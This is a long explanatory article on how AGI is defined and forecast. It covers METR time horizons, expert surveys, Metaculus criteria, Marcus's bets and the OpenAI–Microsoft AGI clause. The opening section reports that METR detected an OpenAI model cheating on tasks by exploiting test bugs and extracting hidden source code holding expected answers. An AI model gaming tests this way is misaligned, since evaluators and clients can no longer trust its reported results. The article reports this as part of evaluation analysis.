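### What counts as a failure

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. It counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

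| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

With the permitted error rate unchanged, the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. This gap is wider than the one between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons.

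METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its suite can measure. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best models of the time.

Code that passes the tests without working properly is a failure for a client who wanted a working program. But scoring it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task legitimately if the instructions had clearly ruled the shortcut out. METR believes that the wording of its prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat.

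### When checking and retrying help

An unreliable worker can be useful if somebody can tell good work from bad more quickly than they could do the work. Suppose a person needs T hours for a task and c hours to check a model's attempt, and the model succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failed attempt, the average time is:

$$c + (1 - p)\,T$$

If a person redoes the task whenever the model fails, delegation saves time on average when c < pT, where c is the time spent checking the model's work, p is its success rate and T is the time a person needs for the task. For a five-hour task and a model that succeeds half the time, checking must take less than two and a half hours. If it takes one hour, the average time falls from 5 hours to 3.5. The calculation leaves out the model's fees and any damage it does, so it suits tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as writing drafts,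 better than tasks like bank transfers.

Checking results can be harder than it looks. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but careful verification showed that their gains were random noise. The volunteers also tested and discarded most of what they tried, and two of the most active told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

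When the model fails a task, the person can ask it to try again instead of redoing the task themselves. How much this helps depends on whether the failures are spread evenly over the tasks. The table compares two models that both succeed half the time on a first attempt, assuming a perfect check after each attempt. The second model follows a pattern like GPT-5's and has a 50% chance of success on the tasks it sometimes completes.

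| Attempts allowed | 50% chance on every task | A third always solved, a third never, a third 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% |
| 7 | 99% | 66% |

The second model solves at most 67% of the tasks, however many attempts it gets. Someone who knows which tasks it never solves can give those to a person and use the model for the rest, but the 50% horizon does not show which tasks those are.

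Models can also check their own work, and METR's figures already account for any mistakes they fix during an attempt. *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that asking a model to reconsider can make right answers wrong as well as fix wrong ones. If a model starts with 80 right answers out of 100, then fixes 5 mistakes and changes 8 right answers to wrong ones, it ends with 77, but a tester who counted only the fixes would report an improvement.

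### How often people succeed on the same tasks

The professionals in Kwa and colleagues' study also failed often. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at tasks that take up to 30 seconds, but in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at longer tasks. They would not have met an 80% requirement on the longer tasks taken together, even though their working times define the scale.

METR calculates task lengths from successful attempts only, so they don't reflect these failures. If ten people try a task and only two succeed, each in an hour, it counts as a one-hour task, just like a task that all ten finish in an hour. A model that completes each task half the time succeeds more often than people on the first and less often on the second.

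Zhao cites an analysis in which Hamilton fitted similar curves to people and AI models and found that human success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer. On Hamilton's curve for people, the 80% horizon is about a twentieth of the 50% horizon, a larger gap than Opus 4.5's. A large gap between the two horizons is therefore weak evidence that a system is unreliable in a way that people are not. However, people may have failed for other reasons, such as giving up on a long task in an unfamiliar project.

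Measured ability also depends on which people are timed. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours could therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. If the task length that models can handle doubles every four months, replacing contractors with maintainers would move the date of reaching a given length by 9 to 17 months, about as much as raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% did for Opus 4.5.

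A tester who wants to know whether a model is as reliable as a professional therefore needs the professionals' success rate on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts and the same rule about shortcuts. If professionals complete 45% of five-hour tasks and the model completes 50%, both fail an 80% requirement, but the model is more reliable.

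## How does the choice of definition move AGI forecasts?

Rewording the question can move an AGI forecast by decades, while requiring greater reliability can delay it by a year or two. The best evidence comes from surveys that randomly assign different wordings to researchers from the same group.

### Every task or every occupation

Since 2016, the research organisation AI Impacts has asked AI researchers four times when machines will outperform people at everything. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the October 2023 survey, answered by 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues the year before.

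Some participants answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

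The comparison is between different people's answers, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some participants one question and others the other. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the 1,714 people who answered about tasks and the 774 who answered about occupations should have had similar views on average. A large gap between their answers must therefore come mainly from the questions.

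The table gives the year when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance. AI Impacts produces this forecast by fitting a smooth curve to each person's estimates and averaging the curves.

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

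AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The survey covers 1,580 researchers but probably underrepresents those at the leading AI companies, because their employers now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers also predate every model released in 2025 and 2026.

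A nurse's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do the nurse's job too. High-level machine intelligence should therefore arrive no earlier than full automation of labor, but forecasters expect it decades earlier.

### Explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities.

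People may think of an occupation as more than a list of tasks. A machine that could plan any lesson, mark any essay and answer any question might still be unable to run a classroom for a year. Someone who thinks of tasks as small pieces of work will expect machines to master them sooner. One result in the preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) fits this explanation. Participants expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but 24 years to outperform people at "every task". The two forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail at a problem that none of them has solved.

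Only the tasks question told participants to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", such as a war that halted research. This can explain only part of the gap. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reports that the original method gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do every task by 2047, but only a 20% chance that it will be able to do every occupation by 2051. If the two questions described the same event and differed only in this assumption, the chance of avoiding disruption could be at most 20/50, or 40%, so researchers would have to think it at least 60% likely that a disaster would seriously set back science by 2051.

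The occupations group also answered more questions first. They estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have made them more cautious about all jobs.

Grace and colleagues also wonder whether people pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". There is little support for this in the jobs that participants named as likely to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56.

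Finally, some participants may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, even though the question told them not to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, makes this mistake when it describes the occupations forecast as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Language models drafted most of the review and people checked it, so the mistake is only weak evidence of how the researchers surveyed read the question.

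AI Impacts could test how much each explanation contributes by changing one feature of the survey at a time, for instance by asking some participants about occupations without the warm-up questions.

### Asking for a year or a probability

Forecasts also change with the form of answer requested, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asked half of its participants to name the years by which the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It gave the other half fixed numbers of years and asked for the chance of success within each. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34.

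The gap between tasks and occupations does not depend on the curves that AI Impacts fitted. Adamczewski looked at the raw answers of people who named years, and their median for a 50% chance was 20 years for every task and 70 years for every occupation.

Adamczewski recommends combining the two questions, which gives a 50% date of 2073. If both wordings describe the same event, combining them reduces the influence of either one. It also makes it harder to quote only the earlier date, which he found people do far more often. But if participants had two different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either. He has only moderate confidence in combining them and would prefer to report a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

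### Stricter targets and changing labels

Other surveys show the more familiar effect, in which a stricter target gets a later date. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median forecasts gave an even chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years.

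The same respondents expected AI to be able to automate 60% of paid tasks within ten years, by 2028. Their answers suggest a date for AGI around 2028 if "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter means just over half of all paid tasks, and closer to 2068 if it means nearly all of them. The Charter also requires AI to outperform people, so both dates could be later.

Two surveys asked experts to forecast "high-level machine intelligence" but defined it differently. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that defined it as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which used the label for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people,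 and the date was about two decades later. Because the surveys asked different people about different machines, the later date does not necessarily mean that experts had become more pessimistic.

Sarma and colleagues confuse these two definitions in one passage, attaching Müller and Bostrom's wording to AI Impacts' results. Elsewhere they usefully list eight definitions of what forecasters might be predicting, including human-level performance at most valuable work, the automation of AI research, and "transformative AI", which changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

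They also separate three events that forecasters often run together:

- A system with the ability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it.
- People use it widely in products or at work.
- It measurably changes productivity, employment or national security.

Decades can pass between a technology's arrival and its broad economic effects. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came 20 to 40 years after factories began to adopt electricity. Software can spread much faster, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users within two months. But a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

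### The Metaculus questions

Two questions on the forecasting website Metaculus are often cited as forecasts of AGI. Each question's resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine when it has been answered, require one system to pass four tests.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A typed Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a contest for chat programs | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
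| Language or knowledge | 90% on questions about what an ambiguous word, such as "it", refers to | At least 75% in every subject of a 57-subject multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | The 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, after training on fewer than ten such exams | 90% on programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, at the first attempt |
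| Game or robotics | Learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and exploring its 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model car from written instructions |
| Median forecast, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Neither question requires the system to be able to hold a job. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus uses a less demanding standard than many definitions of AGI, which probably makes its forecast dates earlier than those from surveys.

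Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for the weaker question moved from April 2027 to August 2028, even though AI models improved greatly on many benchmarks during that time. This suggests that the forecasters were not predicting AI ability in general.

The criteria probably explain this. A leading chatbot has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams in training, which the criteria don't allow, and getting better at mathematics doesn't change that. The Loebner contest is no longer held, and no company earns much by teaching its best model to play an old Atari game under a time limit. Progress on other benchmarks makes little difference if nobody builds and tests a system that follows these rules.

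In August 2025, forecasters expected a median wait of 20 months. Suppose they think the chance of someone meeting the criteria is the same every month. After 11 months without success, the median wait would still be 20 months, so the forecast date would move to March 2028. The passage of time would account for 11 of the 16 months by which the forecast moved. Some of the change may also come from different people taking part, and the forecasters' own comments would be better evidence of their reasons than this calculation.

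The delay is also small compared with the longer trend. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

### Experts' date of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs monthly surveys of a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

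*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the institute in June 2026, gives the panel's forecasts for a demanding definition of AGI. The system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert's date for it is 2050, and the median date among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, is 2047.

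The panel gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Together, these imply about a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2050, so the panel's date for an even chance overall must be later. The calculation is approximate because the median answers to two questions do not combine exactly. AI Impacts' date of 2042 is not conditional on AGI arriving, so comparing it directly with 2050 makes the two forecasts look closer than they are.

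The institute's definition and the second Metaculus question differ in the abilities they require, not only in difficulty. A system that could do every office job brilliantly but could not control a robot would meet the institute's definition and fail the Metaculus question. A system that passed all four Metaculus tests, including assembling the model car, might still be too poor a lawyer to meet the institute's definition.

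### Milestones on the way to AGI

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, mostly avoids the term AGI by predicting a series of milestones. Todd lists them:

- An automated coder can replace all the programmers on a project that is trying to build AGI.
- A superhuman AI researcher can automate all AI research and development.
- A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the project's best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median researcher.
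- A "top-human-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An artificial superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The fourth milestone is closest to the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. An automated coder could be useless at law, teaching or management, so a forecaster could expect one in 2029 and still agree with the panel about 2050.

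How long the later milestones take depends largely on how much an automated coder would speed up AI research. Todd gives about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research and development before 2029, and thinks fully general AI could follow soon after. Someone who expects research to remain slow, perhaps because experiments need scarce computer chips, could accept his estimate for the first milestone but predict a much longer wait for the second. That person and Todd would disagree about how AI progress works, even if they agreed on every definition.

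*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that some tentative extrapolations of recent trends suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. This is another early date for a narrow target, not a forecast for AGI. The paper also notes that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

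### Comparing forecasts

Averaging these dates makes no sense because they refer to different events. The midpoint between the weaker Metaculus question's 2028 and AI Impacts' 2098 for every occupation is 2063, which isn't a forecast of anything in particular. Ranking the dates from optimistic to pessimistic is also misleading. Suppose one forecaster expects an automated coder in 2029, a system that beats nine in ten professionals at every desk job in 2040, and machines that can do every occupation in 2065. Quoting only the first date would make her sound far more optimistic about AI than quoting only the last.

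To compare two forecasts fairly, someone has to turn them into probabilities of the same event by the same date. That means checking:

- which tasks the system must do, and whether they include physical work
- which people it must match or beat
- whether the system only has to exist or people have to use it
- whether the date assumes that AGI will arrive or that nothing disrupts research
- whether the date marks a 50% chance or some other probability

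People who bet on AGI have to settle the same points before they put up any money.

Some researchers describe future AI systems to forecasters instead of asking about AGI. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports on a study that described different rates of AI progress by 2030 and asked economists how likely each was. On average, they gave a 47% chance to moderate progress, in which AI can write high-quality novels and complete complex projects with oversight. They gave a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which AI can do years of research in days, produce prize-winning books and music, and act as independently as a chief executive.

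Forecasters learn much more from these descriptions than from the word "AGI", but each description combines several abilities. If AI could do years of research in days but wrote only mediocre novels, neither description would fit.

### Disagreement about the same target

Clearer definitions would not make forecasters agree. Among people in the 2023 survey who named a year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving, Adamczewski found that the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away. They answered the same question in the same form, yet their answers differ by almost as much as the median answers to the tasks and occupations questions. Part of this range could still come from the definition, because some people may have understood "every task" differently.

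The researchers were even more divided about when machines could do every occupation. Adamczewski used the curve fitted to each person's answers to calculate the chance of this by 2080 and by 2100. One large group of curves gave a chance close to zero and another gave one close to 100%, so an average near 50% describes few of them. Not all researchers seem to realise how far apart they are. When AI Impacts asked a subset how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence, 44% said "not much".

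More specific targets leave less room for interpretation. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, a quarter of experts thought AI was at least 81% likely to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter thought it was at most 30% likely. OpenAI has since announced a proposed solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes. If mathematicians accept the proof and credit it to AI, they will have settled the question well before 2040.

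Experts and the public also disagree about specific outcomes. Portfolio reports that experts on the panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with the staff of Anthropic, where the study was done. In the survey, 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected that by 2030 AI would be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The survey cannot show which group is right. Anthropic's staff know more about AI than most people, but they also have a financial interest in its success, and people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to work there.

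The same survey also found that more than half of the staff thought AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers thought so about their own jobs. These answers are not directly comparable because they concern different jobs. A programmer and a roofer could agree completely about what AI will be able to do and still answer differently.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews gave 103 AI researchers a single definition of AGI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Under that definition, AGI is a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Among the researchers, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% said AGI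 was impossible.

The sample was small, and the researchers still had to decide for themselves what counts as a "wide range" of tasks. But they also disagreed about the technology, with 52.4% thinking AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough and 19.4% thinking current methods were enough. Agreeing on how wide the range must be could resolve some of the dispute about whether AGI already exists, but it would not settle how far current methods can go.

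## Who has changed the standard, and what depended on it?

Supporters of AGI claims say critics raise the standard each time a machine succeeds. Critics say companies and enthusiasts have lowered it so that they can declare success. Checking either accusation requires at least two dated statements by the same person or organisation.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives a short history. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, which many people had treated as a stand-in for thinking, and chess soon mattered less in discussions of intelligence. In 2015 a vision program exceeded estimated human performance at classifying objects, and by 2017 AlphaGo had beaten the best Go players. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing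 test in 2025, and the result got little news coverage.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that people downgrade such tasks to mere mechanical abilities in order to keep humanity special. Chen and colleagues, who claimed in *Nature* that AGI already exists, complain that sceptics shift their hypotheses after each AI success. The complaint is fair when a sceptic never says in advance what result would change their mind.

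This history shows that general opinion has shifted, but not that any particular critic has changed their mind. Many of the people who thought chess required intelligence in 1990 are not the people who are unimpressed by chatbots today.

Some of the shift was also justified. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, which showed that chess was a poor test of general ability in machines. Dropping the test did not change what general ability means, just as a doctor who stops using a blood test because healthy people often test positive has not changed what it means to be ill.

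A change of test is fair if the critic has a reason to distrust the old one other than a machine having passed it. It also helps if the critic gave that reason beforehand. In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation had promised ARC-AGI-3 would give such a warning. Five months later, the foundation declined to say that Astra was AGI, despite its near-perfect score in one harness. The foundation had warned at the benchmark's launch that such a score would not be proof of AGI, so its decision was less of a retreat than it looks.

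### Marcus's criteria from 2014 to 2024

Gary Marcus's standards are easy to check because he keeps publishing them as lists. In 2014 he suggested asking machines questions about films they had watched. On 31 May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on when AGI would arrive. Marcus (2022) required a system to meet at least three of five conditions: following a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing long programs without bugs, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. He later noted that ordinary people could do three of the five.

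Both accusations came up in a 2023 exchange between Shane Legg and Marcus. Legg, who had just described AGI as better than typical human performance, wrote that some people wanted a bar "so high that most humans wouldn't pass it". Marcus replied, "Whose goal post changed? Not mine," and compared Legg's definition to lowering a basketball rim from 10 feet to 7.

He was right that he had not changed his own definition. His distrust of benchmarks was not a reaction to ChatGPT either, since he could quote a 2019 review in which Facebook researchers warned that models exploit accidental patterns in test data.

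The evidence that Legg changed the standard is mixed. The formula he published with Hutter in 2007 had no pass mark to lower. But later in 2023 he co-wrote Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which compares systems with skilled adults at every level above the first, a higher standard than the "typical human" in his post.

Marcus published a longer list in December 2024 for a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, describe four tasks that one might expect of ordinary adults, two that need an expert's ability and four at the limits of the most proficient people:

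| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and summarise it without inventing anything; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
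| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert arbitrary proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. These stakes favour Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91%. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put that chance at 17%.

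A panel of judges whom both men accept will decide. The judges may credit a system for a task nobody has yet tried if it could be done with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count. For the proofs, a system must convert all 20 papers.

Marcus made the test harder between the two bets. In 2022 a system could have passed by doing only the three tasks that ordinary people can do. In 2024 it needed eight tasks, so a system that did all six of the ordinary and expert tasks would still have needed two of the four hardest. But he made the test easier in one way, by leaving out physical tasks such as cooking.

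Forrester complained in September 2026 that Marcus had helped to write a definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to these ten tasks, and that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. The complaint about difficulty is fair, and a reader had already made it under the original announcement. But Forrester has the order of events wrong, because the bet is ten months older than *A Definition of AGI*.

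A better objection is that a low count on the ten tasks is a weak reason for Marcus to deny that Astra is AGI. He and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality, but they did not say that a general system must achieve eight. Similarly, an Olympic medal is strong evidence that someone is fit, but most fit people don't have one.

On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten, as quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. A few days later, he said that Astra had met one or two, according to the second-hand summary *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. Marcus is a party to the bet, and the judges may disagree with both counts.

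It is not clear which tasks he had in mind. Astra's games on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video-game task, but they are small grid puzzles, and the bet covers almost any video game. OpenAI also used Astra to formalise its proposed Navier–Stokes proof. That is relevant to the last task, but it is one proof rather than 20 papers.

### Did companies lower the bar?

In their reply to the *Nature* article, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that some people have recently replaced the original standard of flexible, robust competence with good benchmark scores or the ability to do much of the economy's useful work. They add that the commercial incentives to change the standard grew over the same period.

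The economic standard predates OpenAI by at least a decade. In 2005, three years after Legg's group settled on the name AGI, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson wrote that machines with true human-level intelligence should be able to do "the tasks for which humans get paid". He did not use the term AGI, but he was describing much the same goal.

Nor has OpenAI rewritten its definition. The Charter dates from April 2018, and Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the same wording in a copy archived in March 2019. What its leaders say about AGI has been much less stable:

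| Date | Speaker | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Altman | AGI is "not a super useful term" | The Decoder |
| Late 2025 | Altman | "We built AGI", and people hardly noticed | Reuters |
| Early 2026 | Altman | AGI is a "near-term thing" | Reuters |
| Spring 2026 | Brockman | "70 to 80% there" | R&D World |
| Late August 2026 | Altman | Not quite there, but OpenAI will have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year | Huxiu |
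| Late August 2026 | Mark Chen, chief research officer | 80% of the way | Huxiu |
| 3 September 2026 | Brockman | There, in his personal view | Fried |

Altman's remarks come from Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* and from Huxiu's summary of an interview with *Time*. AI systems improved between late 2025 and August 2026, so if he meant both statements literally, his standard must have risen. He may have been speaking loosely the first time. Either way, it is hard to accuse him of steadily lowering his standard.

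The accusation fits Brockman better. In the interview reported in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he described the AGI he expected as "still going to be jagged" and able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. The Charter sets a harder standard, because it also covers physical work and requires a system to outperform people. Brockman named no standard in September, so it is unknown whether he used the easier one then. His estimate could also have risen between spring and September because Astra was a better model. Rebecca Johnson, the AI evaluation researcher, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra.

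Jensen Huang has also changed his grounds for saying that AGI has arrived. According to TechSpot (2026), in March 2026 he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and imagined one building a billion-dollar app that then fades away. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. His March standard was low by almost any published definition. In September he announced AGI again, this time citing Astra, without explaining what had been missing in March.

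### The contract with Microsoft

For nearly seven years, a declaration of AGI could also have had large financial consequences. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" in return. Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI. According to Huxiu, OpenAI set this limit because it considered AGI too important to belong to one company, though investors could profit until AGI was reached.

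The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter was too vague for a contract. In December 2024, The Information reported that under an unpublished 2023 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

A profit test is easier to apply than the Charter's definition, although its wording referred to the ability to make the money, which people could dispute before any came in. It also measures something different, since a company could earn $100 billion from a modest assistant with a billion subscribers, while a far more intelligent system might earn little because it cost too much to run.

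According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Futurism, some Microsoft executives considered the contract's clause "arbitrary and unenforceable". OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI on the strength of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, though coding is a very narrow test of general intelligence. The contract gave Microsoft the opposite interest. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real test was the world economy growing at 10%.

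Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025). That month, it signed a new agreement with Microsoft that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). If the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including those made after AGI.

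The companies did not name the experts or say what definition they would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. The panel could have stopped OpenAI from judging its own work, but its members would still have had to decide what counted as AGI. The revenue share alone was about 20% of what OpenAI took in.

Reuters compares this arrangement with catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters such as hurricanes. A reinsurer and its bondholders fought a five-year legal battle over a 2008 storm because the terms were vague. Newer bonds base payouts on measurements anyone can check, such as wind speed at a particular place.

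On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement, published by both Microsoft and OpenAI (2026), that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they replaced the trigger with dates. The terms published by Microsoft (2026) on 27 April do not mention AGI:

| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
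| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI, then the panel | Nobody needs to |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also takes the phrase to refer to the clause.

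A little over four months later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". When they asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said, according to Huxiu, that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft. A year earlier, his answer could have started a dispute over billions of dollars. Huxiu sensibly doesn't infer a motive from the order of events, since companies rewrite contracts for many reasons. But the order does rule out the suspicion that he made the claim to escape payments to Microsoft.

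Other funding for OpenAI may still have depended on the term "AGI". Reuters cites a report in The Information that part of Amazon's investment in early 2026 could depend on OpenAI either achieving AGI or listing its shares.

### Should people stop using the term?

One alternative is to name a particular ability. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, say they want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. This goal is more specific than AGI, but The Decoder quotes them as saying they will "define what that means" when the time comes. If they choose the test after seeing the system, they will have the same problem.

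Some company leaders prefer a different label. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks "AGI" sounds too much like science fiction and uses "powerful AI", which he compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre. Altman now talks about superintelligence, such as an AI that does the US president's job better than a person. Neither label makes it easier to decide whether a given system qualifies.

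Google DeepMind's levels and its later profile of ten faculties avoid a single yes-or-no verdict. A buyer can learn more from being told that a system is above the median at reasoning and below it at memory than from the label "AGI". But a law that imposes duties on powerful systems still has to specify the level at which those duties begin.

The most radical proposal is *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence is not general. They say people are good at what evolution needed them to do and cannot see what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is good at chess only by human standards, because programs that beat him are not hard to write.

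They want researchers to pursue "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. Such a system could learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly it learns. They do not expect one model to do everything, because a system with limited resources will do better if it specialises. For example, they think the AI that folds proteins should be a different one from the AI that folds laundry.

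Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, says the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He says a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have unlimited time or memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

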